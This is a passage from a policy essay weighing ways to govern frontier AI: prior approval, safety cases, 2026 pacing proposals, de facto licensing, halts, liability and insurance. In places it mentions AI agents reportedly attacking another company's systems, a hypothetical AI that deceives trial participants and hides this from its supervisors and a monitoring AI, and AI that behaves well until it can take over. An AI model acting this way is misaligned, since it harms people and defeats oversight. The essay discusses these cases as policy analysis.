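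Allowing the official to lower the thresholds would help, but the process would still be slow. A change could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication, so a threshold might be two and a half years old before a routine review replaced it. By then, at the rate of improvement assumed above, developers would need only about a sixteenth of the compute to reach the same capability. Designating individual models, as the EU can, would be much faster. To limit the agency's power, a legislature could make each designation expire after a year unless legislators voted to extend it.

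## The case for approval before training or release

An agency that can designate individual models could act within days of learning that one was dangerous. Even that would be too late if someone had already stolen the model's weights or used the model to help start an epidemic. Supporters of prior approval want developers to show that a system is safe enough before training or releasing it, much as drug companies do before selling a new medicine.

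### What waiting is worth

The best argument for prior approval is that some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a new model would bring $100 billion of benefits but might cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the only choices are to release it or abandon it, releasing it is better as long as the chance of disaster is below 1%. Now suppose the developer could first run three months of tests that would reveal for certain whether the disaster would happen, at a cost of $5 billion in lost benefits. Testing first is then better than immediate release whenever the chance of disaster is above about 0.05%.

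The threshold falls so far because a company that delays a model can still release it later, but it cannot undo a disaster the release causes. Prior approval is much less useful for a product like an accounting chatbot, whose developer can correct mistakes after customers complain.

The calculation also assumes that the tests work. If three months of testing revealed nothing useful, society would lose $5 billion and face the same choice as before. The value of a compulsory wait depends on the evidence or protection that the developer can produce during it.

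### Reversing the burden of proof

A regulator who wants to stop something ordinarily has to show that it is dangerous, but under a reversed burden of proof the developer has to show that it is safe enough.

The burden of proof changes the outcome only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the acceptable risk is 1% and experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5%. The regulator can't show that the risk is above 1%, and the developer can't show that it is below. The model goes ahead if the regulator has the burden of proof and waits if the developer has it. Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that for many frontier models, neither side will be able to prove its case.

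Bengio and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of showing that their models are safe, partly because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. The ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further improvements. They also doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to find every problem themselves.

The developer would set out its argument in a safety case, which companies already prepare for aircraft, medical devices and military software. In it, the developer would identify the hazards, describe the protections against them, and argue from evidence that the system will stay within agreed limits. The claims have to be specific enough that someone could disprove them.

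For example, a developer might claim that its model would not significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model is weak, the developer could show that novices do no better with it than with a search engine. If the model is strong, the developer would have to show that its filters stop dangerous requests, that skilled outsiders can't get round them, and that thieves can't steal the weights. An outsider who found a jailbreak would disprove part of this argument, and the developer would have to repair that part.

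One rule can therefore impose light requirements on weak models and strict ones on strong models, without legislators having to list the safeguards for each level of capability. The government would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, hire people who can check the arguments, and run its own tests. For exceptionally capable systems, Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license development and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.

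### How much precaution should cost

Versions of the precautionary principle differ on how much people should give up to avoid a risk. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defended a very strict version in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argued that if people suspect an action could severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it unless they are nearly certain it is safe. They rejected cost-benefit analysis for such cases because the loss might be infinite, and concluded that governments should severely limit genetically modified organisms. Weitzman, by contrast, had used genetically modified crops as an example of a risk that people understood fairly well.

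This rule would probably amount to a ban on frontier AI, since no developer can offer near-certainty about its most capable models. But the rule could also forbid that ban, if the ban might let a hostile state develop AI first and that might be catastrophic too. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this kind of objection to strong precaution, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes his complaint that it ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

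Sunstein's alternative, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), was the anti-catastrophe principle. It applies when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can put a reliable probability on it. Regulators should then give special weight to avoiding that outcome, while still considering any dangers the precautions create, choosing the cheapest measure that gives the same protection, and paying attention to who bears the cost.

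For AI, these limits favour requiring approval for a few very capable models over a general ban, if approval would remove most of the danger. A regulator would also have to ask whether delaying one developer helps a more careless one. The principle is less helpful if every effective measure is extremely expensive, because it gives no figure for how much expense is too much.

International law has a similar limit. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that this principle now extends beyond the environment and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI's risk of extinction. This reading is ambitious, and they acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court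 had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Their argument gives governments a reason to negotiate rules on AI, but it is unlikely to make an unwilling government adopt any.

### June 2026: a power to block releases

In 2026, Dario Amodei made some of the most detailed proposals for prior approval, and they grew stricter between June and November. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety testing. Quartz reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's.

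Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. At least one independent evaluator would review the results. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk.

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Amodei compared his proposal with the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that the release of models that failed high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". The proposal is closer to the rules for aircraft and drugs than to those for cars, because government agencies approve new aircraft designs and new drugs before anyone can sell them, whereas American carmakers certify their own cars.

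Under the June plan, a company's size and its model's training compute determined whether it had to test the model, and the results determined what happened next. A large developer with a harmless model would pay for the tests and then release it. This tied strictness to risk better than the FRONTIER Act's tiers do, though a small company with a dangerous model would still escape testing. The plan's larger gap was that it controlled only releases. A model can also do harm while its developer is testing it, or after someone steals it.

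### September: slowing the frontier

By September, Amodei no longer thought testing was enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems during a test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

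He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He called this "pacing" and distinguished it from a halt. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

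Amodei thought the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from experiments at the time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks. Current models can do both, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

That is a reasonable purpose for a delay, but it leaves open how anyone would know when safety work had caught up with capabilities. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" in practice, and warned that policymakers might turn to a flawed version if this stayed unclear.

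### November: five principles

Amodei's November essay was more specific. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out what he wanted from legislation:

- a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally
- compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, with a government power to block training and internal use as well as releases
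- evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have
- a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Amodei considered two methods for the last of these. One would cap the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. The other, which Amodei prefers, would block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh describes this rule, combined with the power to block training, as close to a "license to train".

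Blocking training closes the gap in the June plan, but it leaves the developer without a finished model to test. The safety case would have to rest on predictions from earlier models and on evidence that the developer could contain the new model if those predictions were wrong.

The speed limit could be the 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model helps build later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The same wait also becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every four months, a company that waits 60 to 90 days does its research with models about 60% to 70% as capable as its best. If capability doubles every two months, those models are only about 35% to 50% as capable.

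In a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, a 60 to 90 day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the delay helpful but too short. The estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. A rule that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities would achieve less, particularly if companies split a large improvement into several small ones.

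Lifland also estimated the effect of Anthropic's voluntary measures. The company's 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. Postponing a training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. If these estimates are even roughly right, a regulator who wants to slow AI research should pay more attention to which models researchers use than to when training runs happen.

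### An evaluator that cannot say no

In June, OpenAI also proposed compulsory evaluation, but with no power to block training or release. Khan (2026) reviewed the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

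| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage covered | Release | Public release | Training, internal use and release |
| If the model looks too dangerous | Government can block or delay it | Developer decides and publishes its response | Government can block it |
| What makes the rules stricter | Poor test results | Greater capability brings an evaluation, but no veto | Capabilities that outgrow safeguards, with a longer wait if an agency orders one |

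The deadline rule matters most when CAISI is busy. Suppose five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes six weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks. CAISI finishes two evaluations in time, and the other three developers can release their models unchecked. If developers had to wait for CAISI to finish, two models would be four weeks late and the last would be ten weeks late. Khan suggests a limited extension as a compromise. A four-week extension would leave only one model unchecked.

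OpenAI's plan has the advantage of keeping any single official from deciding what people can use, and bad publicity or the threat of a lawsuit might persuade a developer to follow CAISI's advice. Khan thinks this approach works for most of the plan but fails for catastrophes, because a developer can still release a dangerous model after disclosure, and holding the developer liable afterward doesn't undo the release.

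OpenAI's leaders have since described a stricter standard. In September, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026), Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they could make an "extremely strong case" that people could control the result. This applies the logic of a safety case before training. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But Parekh points out that the essay names no government role or means of enforcement, so the company would still decide whether its own case was strong enough.

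### Licensing without a statute

While Congress debated, the Trump administration began to control releases without a new law. In a June executive order, it asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Access was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On June 12, two days after Anthropic asked Congress to create a legal power to block dangerous models, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again starting July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

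The description fits because a licence is permission a company needs before it can act. No statute requires one for AI models, but a developer that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to ask first. A statute would normally also set an approval standard, a deadline, and a way to appeal. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that even basic information about the arrangement was unavailable.

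These events show that a government can stop a model quickly, and why people fear giving officials that power. Quartz reported that the administration had decided to put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An official who can block a model for secret reasons could use that power to punish a refusal like this one, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish the punishment from a real security decision.

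Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" for decisions to block a model. Khan notes that American administrative law already requires agencies to consult the public and give reasons when they change binding requirements, and that OpenAI's blueprint left that process out. Lifland expects judgments to be disputed under any process because the science of risk assessment is weak, but still prefers a government veto to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

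The risk of unchecked state power is a serious objection to licensing, but it applies more strongly to what the United States did in 2026 than to a well-written licensing law. Such a law could require officials to publish their reasons, decide within a fixed time and defend their decisions in court. Because the United States had no such law, companies faced government control with fewer protections.

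### Who would write the tests

Axios predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules or people meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026) makes this accusation against the September plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that every part of it would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise its proposals whenever they became inconvenient.

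Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Entry-level jobs at Anthropic pay around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who has the same skills and works in the same office for a fifth of that will probably apply for a job there eventually. If the evaluator earns as much as the employees, the money will most likely come from funders with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Bank supervisors, by contrast, are backed by the government.

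The November version would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which addresses the lack of legal force but not the problem of pay. Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan implied a budget for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year. If it all went on $400,000 salaries, it would pay for 250 people, or 50 for each developer. That would be a substantial team, although senior engineers cost much more and CAISI has other work. The government would also have to hire many of these people from the companies, so Khan wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before they can return.

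Writing the tests may give more influence than running them. There is no accepted way to measure how far AI has automated its own development, and OpenAI's plan would have CAISI create one with the companies. Companies that help define this measure would also help decide what counts as dangerous. Khan would let companies contribute but have CAISI publish its methods, get independent checks on them and keep the final say.

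Capture could also harm smaller competitors. Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt most of them, but a growing company would face the full cost of testing once it passed the thresholds. Public funding for the tests would help. None of these measures would eliminate capture, but neither would leaving the rules unwritten, since industry opposition helped remove compulsory evaluation from two state bills.

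### When nobody can make a good safety case

Some people who want to slow AI down think safety cases are the wrong tool for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous.

Under a strict reversed burden of proof, that would mean no such model could go ahead. Westover instead expects auditors to approve weak cases, because the arguments would be complicated, the standards vague and the pressure to continue enormous. Companies would then carry on with official approval. Vague standards would also make it easy for a regulator to favour one company over another.

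Westover also objects that, even if the judgments were perfect, blocking only dangerous releases would let developers continue at full speed until the danger was close, when it may be too late to stop. Thieves could also steal the methods for building a dangerous model before its developer had finished it. The power to block training that Amodei proposes would help, but only if regulators used it early.

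Westover would start with blunter limits. Companies might have to stop using models less than six months old for AI research, or models made after January 2026. They might also have to cut the computing power they use for that research to zero, or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. An inspector can check a model's age more easily than its goals. But these limits would slow careful and careless companies equally, and Parekh reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

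A law could combine the two approaches by setting a fixed limit that applies unless a company makes a convincing safety case. If nobody knew how to make one, the limit would stay in force. Auditors would still face pressure to approve bad arguments, but a company would at least need an exemption to exceed the limit, rather than being free to proceed unless someone vetoed it.

### Calls for a halt

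An open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies to pause the most advanced work for six months, and none did. By late 2026 the proposals were more ambitious. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to continue, American companies would resume as slowly as possible without losing their lead, while the government tried to slow China down. Westover would first seek an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely.

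In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. That ban is an encouraging precedent, since almost every country has joined it and accepts inspections. But many governments expect AI to make their citizens rich, which few expected of chemical weapons.

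In February 2026, Amodei's company dropped its own general promise to pause. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely.

Lifland disputes the last of these most directly. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but he mentions international agreement only briefly. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not do it alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. The disagreement is mostly about how hard the safety research is. Amodei's waits and thresholds might be enough if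 the research needs one more year, but they clearly aren't if it needs ten.

### The cost of delay

A halt might also be hard to reverse. In the LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on momentum. If a pause frightened investors away, the money might not return, and people would go without the benefits for much longer than planned.

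The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She argues that the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little.

Whether she is right depends on the length of the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a three-month delay would result in 5 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. A ten-year halt would result in 200 million more deaths, so it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points.

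These assumptions are generous to AI, since new treatments take years to reach patients. Even so, the first condition is fairly easy to meet for anyone who takes extinction seriously. The second requires a much higher estimate of the danger, which many supporters of a halt hold, and confidence that the extra years would remove a good part of it. The case for waiting a few months is therefore much stronger than the case for halting for a decade, and a person can accept the wait without supporting the halt.

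### China and the limits of acting alone

If American rules only moved development to China, they might make the world less safe. To address this risk, Amodei would combine regulation at home with strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to China's remote use of data centres abroad, and better protection against theft. He also wants to stop distillation from American models. He argues that these measures would allow the United States to take more care.

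Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. Suppose that China is six months behind and could advance at half its present speed without American help. If the United States stopped completely, China would need a year to catch up instead of six months. If it slowed to half speed, the gap would stay the same.

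Nobody knows the true fraction, and it would probably rise as Chinese companies learned to do more by themselves. But the example shows why a short domestic delay shrinks the American lead less than it seems to, and why a slowdown lasting many years needs China's agreement.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took after a summit in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America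 reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

None of these steps limits what either country can train. A hotline is useful after something has gone wrong, and it requires little trust because each government decides what to report. A limit on training would require each country to have a way to check activity inside the other's data centres, which both governments treat as a matter of national security.

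Westover argues that a pause now would involve enough sacrifice to show China that the United States was serious, while a promise to stop later would be hard to believe and might leave too little time to negotiate. That is plausible, but a pause would also give up something American negotiators could have traded for a Chinese pause. A short pause with a fixed end date would reduce this problem, because China would have to agree to something before that date to have the pause extended. The chip controls create a similar difficulty. They protect the American lead that makes a domestic delay feasible, but China may demand their removal as a condition of an agreement.

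## The case for making developers pay for risk

Approval rules and mandatory waiting periods need someone in government to judge how dangerous a model is before it does any harm. Liability leaves that judgment to the developer, which has to pay if it judges wrongly. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks liability should be the main tool of AI governance, with regulation filling the gaps.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from the fact that a developer profits from a more capable model while other people bear much of the risk. Governments sometimes correct this kind of mismatch with a tax. A carbon tax works because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount to climate change, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, officials can't measure the danger of a training run well enough to tax it,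 but investigators may be able to trace a disaster to the system that caused it.

### Why liability could work without a regulator

Damages grow with the harm. A company that causes $10 million of damage owes $10 million, and one that causes $10 billion owes a thousand times as much. No legislator has to choose a compute threshold or keep it up to date.

Liability also gives developers a reason to act on risks that only they know about. Suppose a company's engineers find a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage and would cost $20 million to fix. The expected damage is $50 million. If the company would have to pay for that damage, it saves money by fixing the flaw, even if no regulator knows about it.

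Making developers pay for risk works best under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. In the model by Kolstad and colleagues, R(x), the chance that the company has to pay, is then 1, so the company chooses the level of precaution that is best for society.

Negligence rules make a company pay only if it was careless. Weil worries that they would require only well-established precautions, and nobody has established how to make very capable AI safe. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to invent better precautions. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite, which the law already treats as abnormally dangerous.

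Under negligence law, courts can require more care than is common in an industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's owners for not equipping it with a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that sank. An AI developer likewise could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

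Supporters of strict liability also tend to overlook one of its costs. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance or similar cover. If developers insure against the same injuries, customers end up paying for both policies, and the gain in safety may not be worth the extra expense. This argument is good for small, common injuries but weaker for catastrophes, because ordinary policies exclude many of them.

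### Where liability stops working

Suppose the engineers find another flaw, with a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. It would also cost $20 million to fix. Fixing it would save society $500 million on average. But a company with $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so the fix would save the company only $5 million on average. A company that cared only about money would leave the flaw alone.

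This is the judgment-proof problem, and past disasters show how large it could be. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each survive a $20 billion bill, but that many AI start-ups could not. Some of those start-ups have since become much richer, but no company could pay $16 trillion.

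If the disaster is bad enough, there may also be no working court in which to sue, and after extinction there would be nobody to bring a claim. Developers would never pay damages for the outcome that most worries supporters of strict rules, so the prospect of paying can't deter them from risking it.

Some harms also fall outside liability even when everyone involved could pay damages. Weil imagines Meta publishing a model, Chinese companies learning from it and catching up, and OpenAI responding by rushing out a system that causes a disaster. No court would hold Meta responsible. Liability also gives a company little reward for safety research that helps its competitors, as Weil acknowledged in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

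Legislators have done little to strengthen liability for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53 dropped the emphasis on liability found in the vetoed SB 1047, and the new law's capped fines are no substitute. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. California's suit against OpenAI over the July 2026 attack may show how far existing law reaches.

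### Weil's repair: paying for near misses

Weil's solution is to charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug then injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each.

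Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But the company could not have been confident that a system that would deceive its supervisors would fail in such a limited way. Suppose a jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant another $20 million.

The extra money would be punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. American courts usually reserve these for malice or recklessness, and dislike awards that are a high multiple of the harm, which in Weil's example is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) replies that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a major change in the law.

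Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least have seen the system fail. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation. But a jury's mistake could cost a company billions of dollars at once, whereas a regulator can revise its estimate the next year.

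### A worked example

The size of the award depends on how often small accidents happen. Suppose, for illustration, that deploying a model carries a 1% chance of a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

A 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $100 million. If the developer could not pay after a catastrophe, it has to pay for this risk through damages for small accidents instead. Only one deployment in 100 leads to such an accident, so the developer has to pay $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion, in extra damages for each one, which is a thousand times the harm the accident did.

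Weil's drug-trial calculation leaves out this division. It sets the extra damages equal to the expected catastrophic loss, which is enough only if the small accident is certain to happen. In this example, the extra damages would be $100 million per accident, so the developer would expect to pay only $1 million per deployment, a hundredth of the right amount.

When the division is done correctly, the damages can again exceed what the developer can pay. A developer with $5 billion that owes $10 billion would face only about half of the intended penalty. In general, if p is the chance of the small accident, q the chance of the catastrophe, L the catastrophic loss and W the developer's wealth, the extra damages are qL/p. Ignoring the ordinary damages, the developer can pay the extra damages in full only if p/q is at least L/W.

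| Developer's wealth | Catastrophic loss | Small accidents needed per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $1 trillion | 200 |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 10 |
| $100 billion | $80 quadrillion | 800,000 |

The example has 100 small accidents per catastrophe, which is enough for punitive damages to cover the catastrophic loss if the richer developer pays them, but not if the poorer one does. In the last row, the loss is everyone's lives, valued at $10 million each. No developer is rich enough for punitive damages to cover that loss unless small accidents are extremely common.

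Weil's approach also works only if the small accidents come before the catastrophe. In the example they usually would, because they are 100 times as likely. But an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over might cause no small accidents. Weil accepts that his approach would then fail, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give his view some support, since they did limited damage and pointed to a larger danger. They are weaker evidence about a system that is better at hiding its intentions.

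A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose it halves the chance of a small accident to 0.5%. The correct award would double to $20 billion, but if the court still awarded $10 billion, the developer's expected bill would halve. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest precautions might work only on the smaller risk. Trout adds that companies may see good lawyers as a safer investment than good safety research.

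Weil's fix therefore works well when the developer is rich and the danger often appears first in a mild form, such as careless AI agents that break into computers. It is much weaker for a danger that gives no warning.

### Mandatory insurance

Insurance would replace a rare, enormous bill with a regular premium, which the developer would pay whether or not an accident happened. In the worked example, covering the whole catastrophe would cost about $100 million per deployment, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The developer could lower the premium by convincing the insurer that its model was safer.

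Weil would require developers to buy more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up enough capital instead, could not deploy the model. This amounts to requiring an insurer's approval before deployment, and the insurer would lose its own money by approving a dangerous model.

An insurance requirement works only if developers are liable for the harm they cause, because a developer that would owe nothing for a disaster has no liability to insure. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause.

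It is also limited by how much the insurance industry can cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most coverage any company can buy at about $20 billion, and the surplus capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. A single $1 trillion catastrophe would use up nearly all of that surplus. With a $20 billion policy, the catastrophe in the example would add only about $2 million to a fair premium, instead of $100 million, and the public would still bear the other 98% of the loss.

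For now, many insurers are trying to avoid AI altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Because many businesses avoid activities they can't insure, CSIS describes the industry as regulating AI "by withdrawal". These exclusions may discourage some risky uses, but they give developers no guidance on how to make a model safer.

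### When insurers improve safety

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that won't bear the full loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers respond with inspections, safety conditions and lower premiums for careful customers, but the evidence is mixed on whether these measures are enough.

The studies collected in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggest that insurance reduced large pollution accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. It had little benefit for small, frequent pollution and sometimes made matters worse. One likely reason is that inspecting a customer is worth the expense only when the possible claim is large. People in the industry told the author, Cristian Trout, that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

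Car insurers have a good record too. They paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

Insurance against cyberattacks is the closest comparison to AI, and its record is less clear. Tech Policy Press credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard in business. But Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers also hire lawyers who hide damaging information after an attack. This lowers the insurer's costs without making anyone safer. Strict liability would reduce the temptation to hide evidence of carelessness, because companies would be liable whether or not they had been careless.

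The oil spill results are encouraging because an AI catastrophe would also be a large, rare accident that mostly harmed outsiders. One difference is that an insurer knows what a sound storage tank looks like and can inspect it for corrosion. In a review of how insurers price catastrophes, Trout concludes that they cope with dangers they have identified but struggle with those nobody has thought of.

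Trout recommends a compulsory policy that covers only catastrophes, ideally from one mutual insurer owned by the developers. Developers could not use a captive insurer, which is owned by the company it covers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but the design makes sense because a single insurer would not lose customers to a rival with laxer standards, and safety research it paid for would benefit all its members.

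### Spreading the loss more widely

Friedman would make other developers pay whatever the responsible company can't. Suppose one of five developers causes $100 billion of damage and can pay $20 billion. The other four would owe the remaining $80 billion, or $20 billion each if they shared it equally. Friedman would instead have riskier companies pay more, using a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue.

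Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch its competitors and to give them useful safety tools. This is an advantage over ordinary liability, which rewards a company only for making its own models safer. To limit moral hazard, the other developers would normally pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. Friedman would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse might be dangerous, for example because a less careful rival would buy its technology.

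The pool would still be too small for the worst disasters. A $16 trillion bill split five ways is $3.2 trillion each. A serious AI disaster would also probably lower the value of every AI company just as payment came due, and one developer's carelessness could bankrupt a careful developer.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, while the developer pays them high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards paying for the damage. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

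The bond contract has to define the disaster that triggers a payout. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying out as soon as an AI system gained unauthorised access to a set amount of resources would be faster, but that event might not indicate a catastrophe. The bond's interest rate would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety, because otherwise the bond would give the developer little reason to take care.

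AI Frontiers estimates that investors would want a return of 10% to 14% a year on the bonds. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover $350 million to $500 million. The market might eventually grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion, at most 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss. The bonds might be more useful as a way to learn how investors judge the risk. If nobody would buy them at a plausible rate, that would suggest investors thought the risk was higher than developers admitted.

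### The government as insurer of last resort

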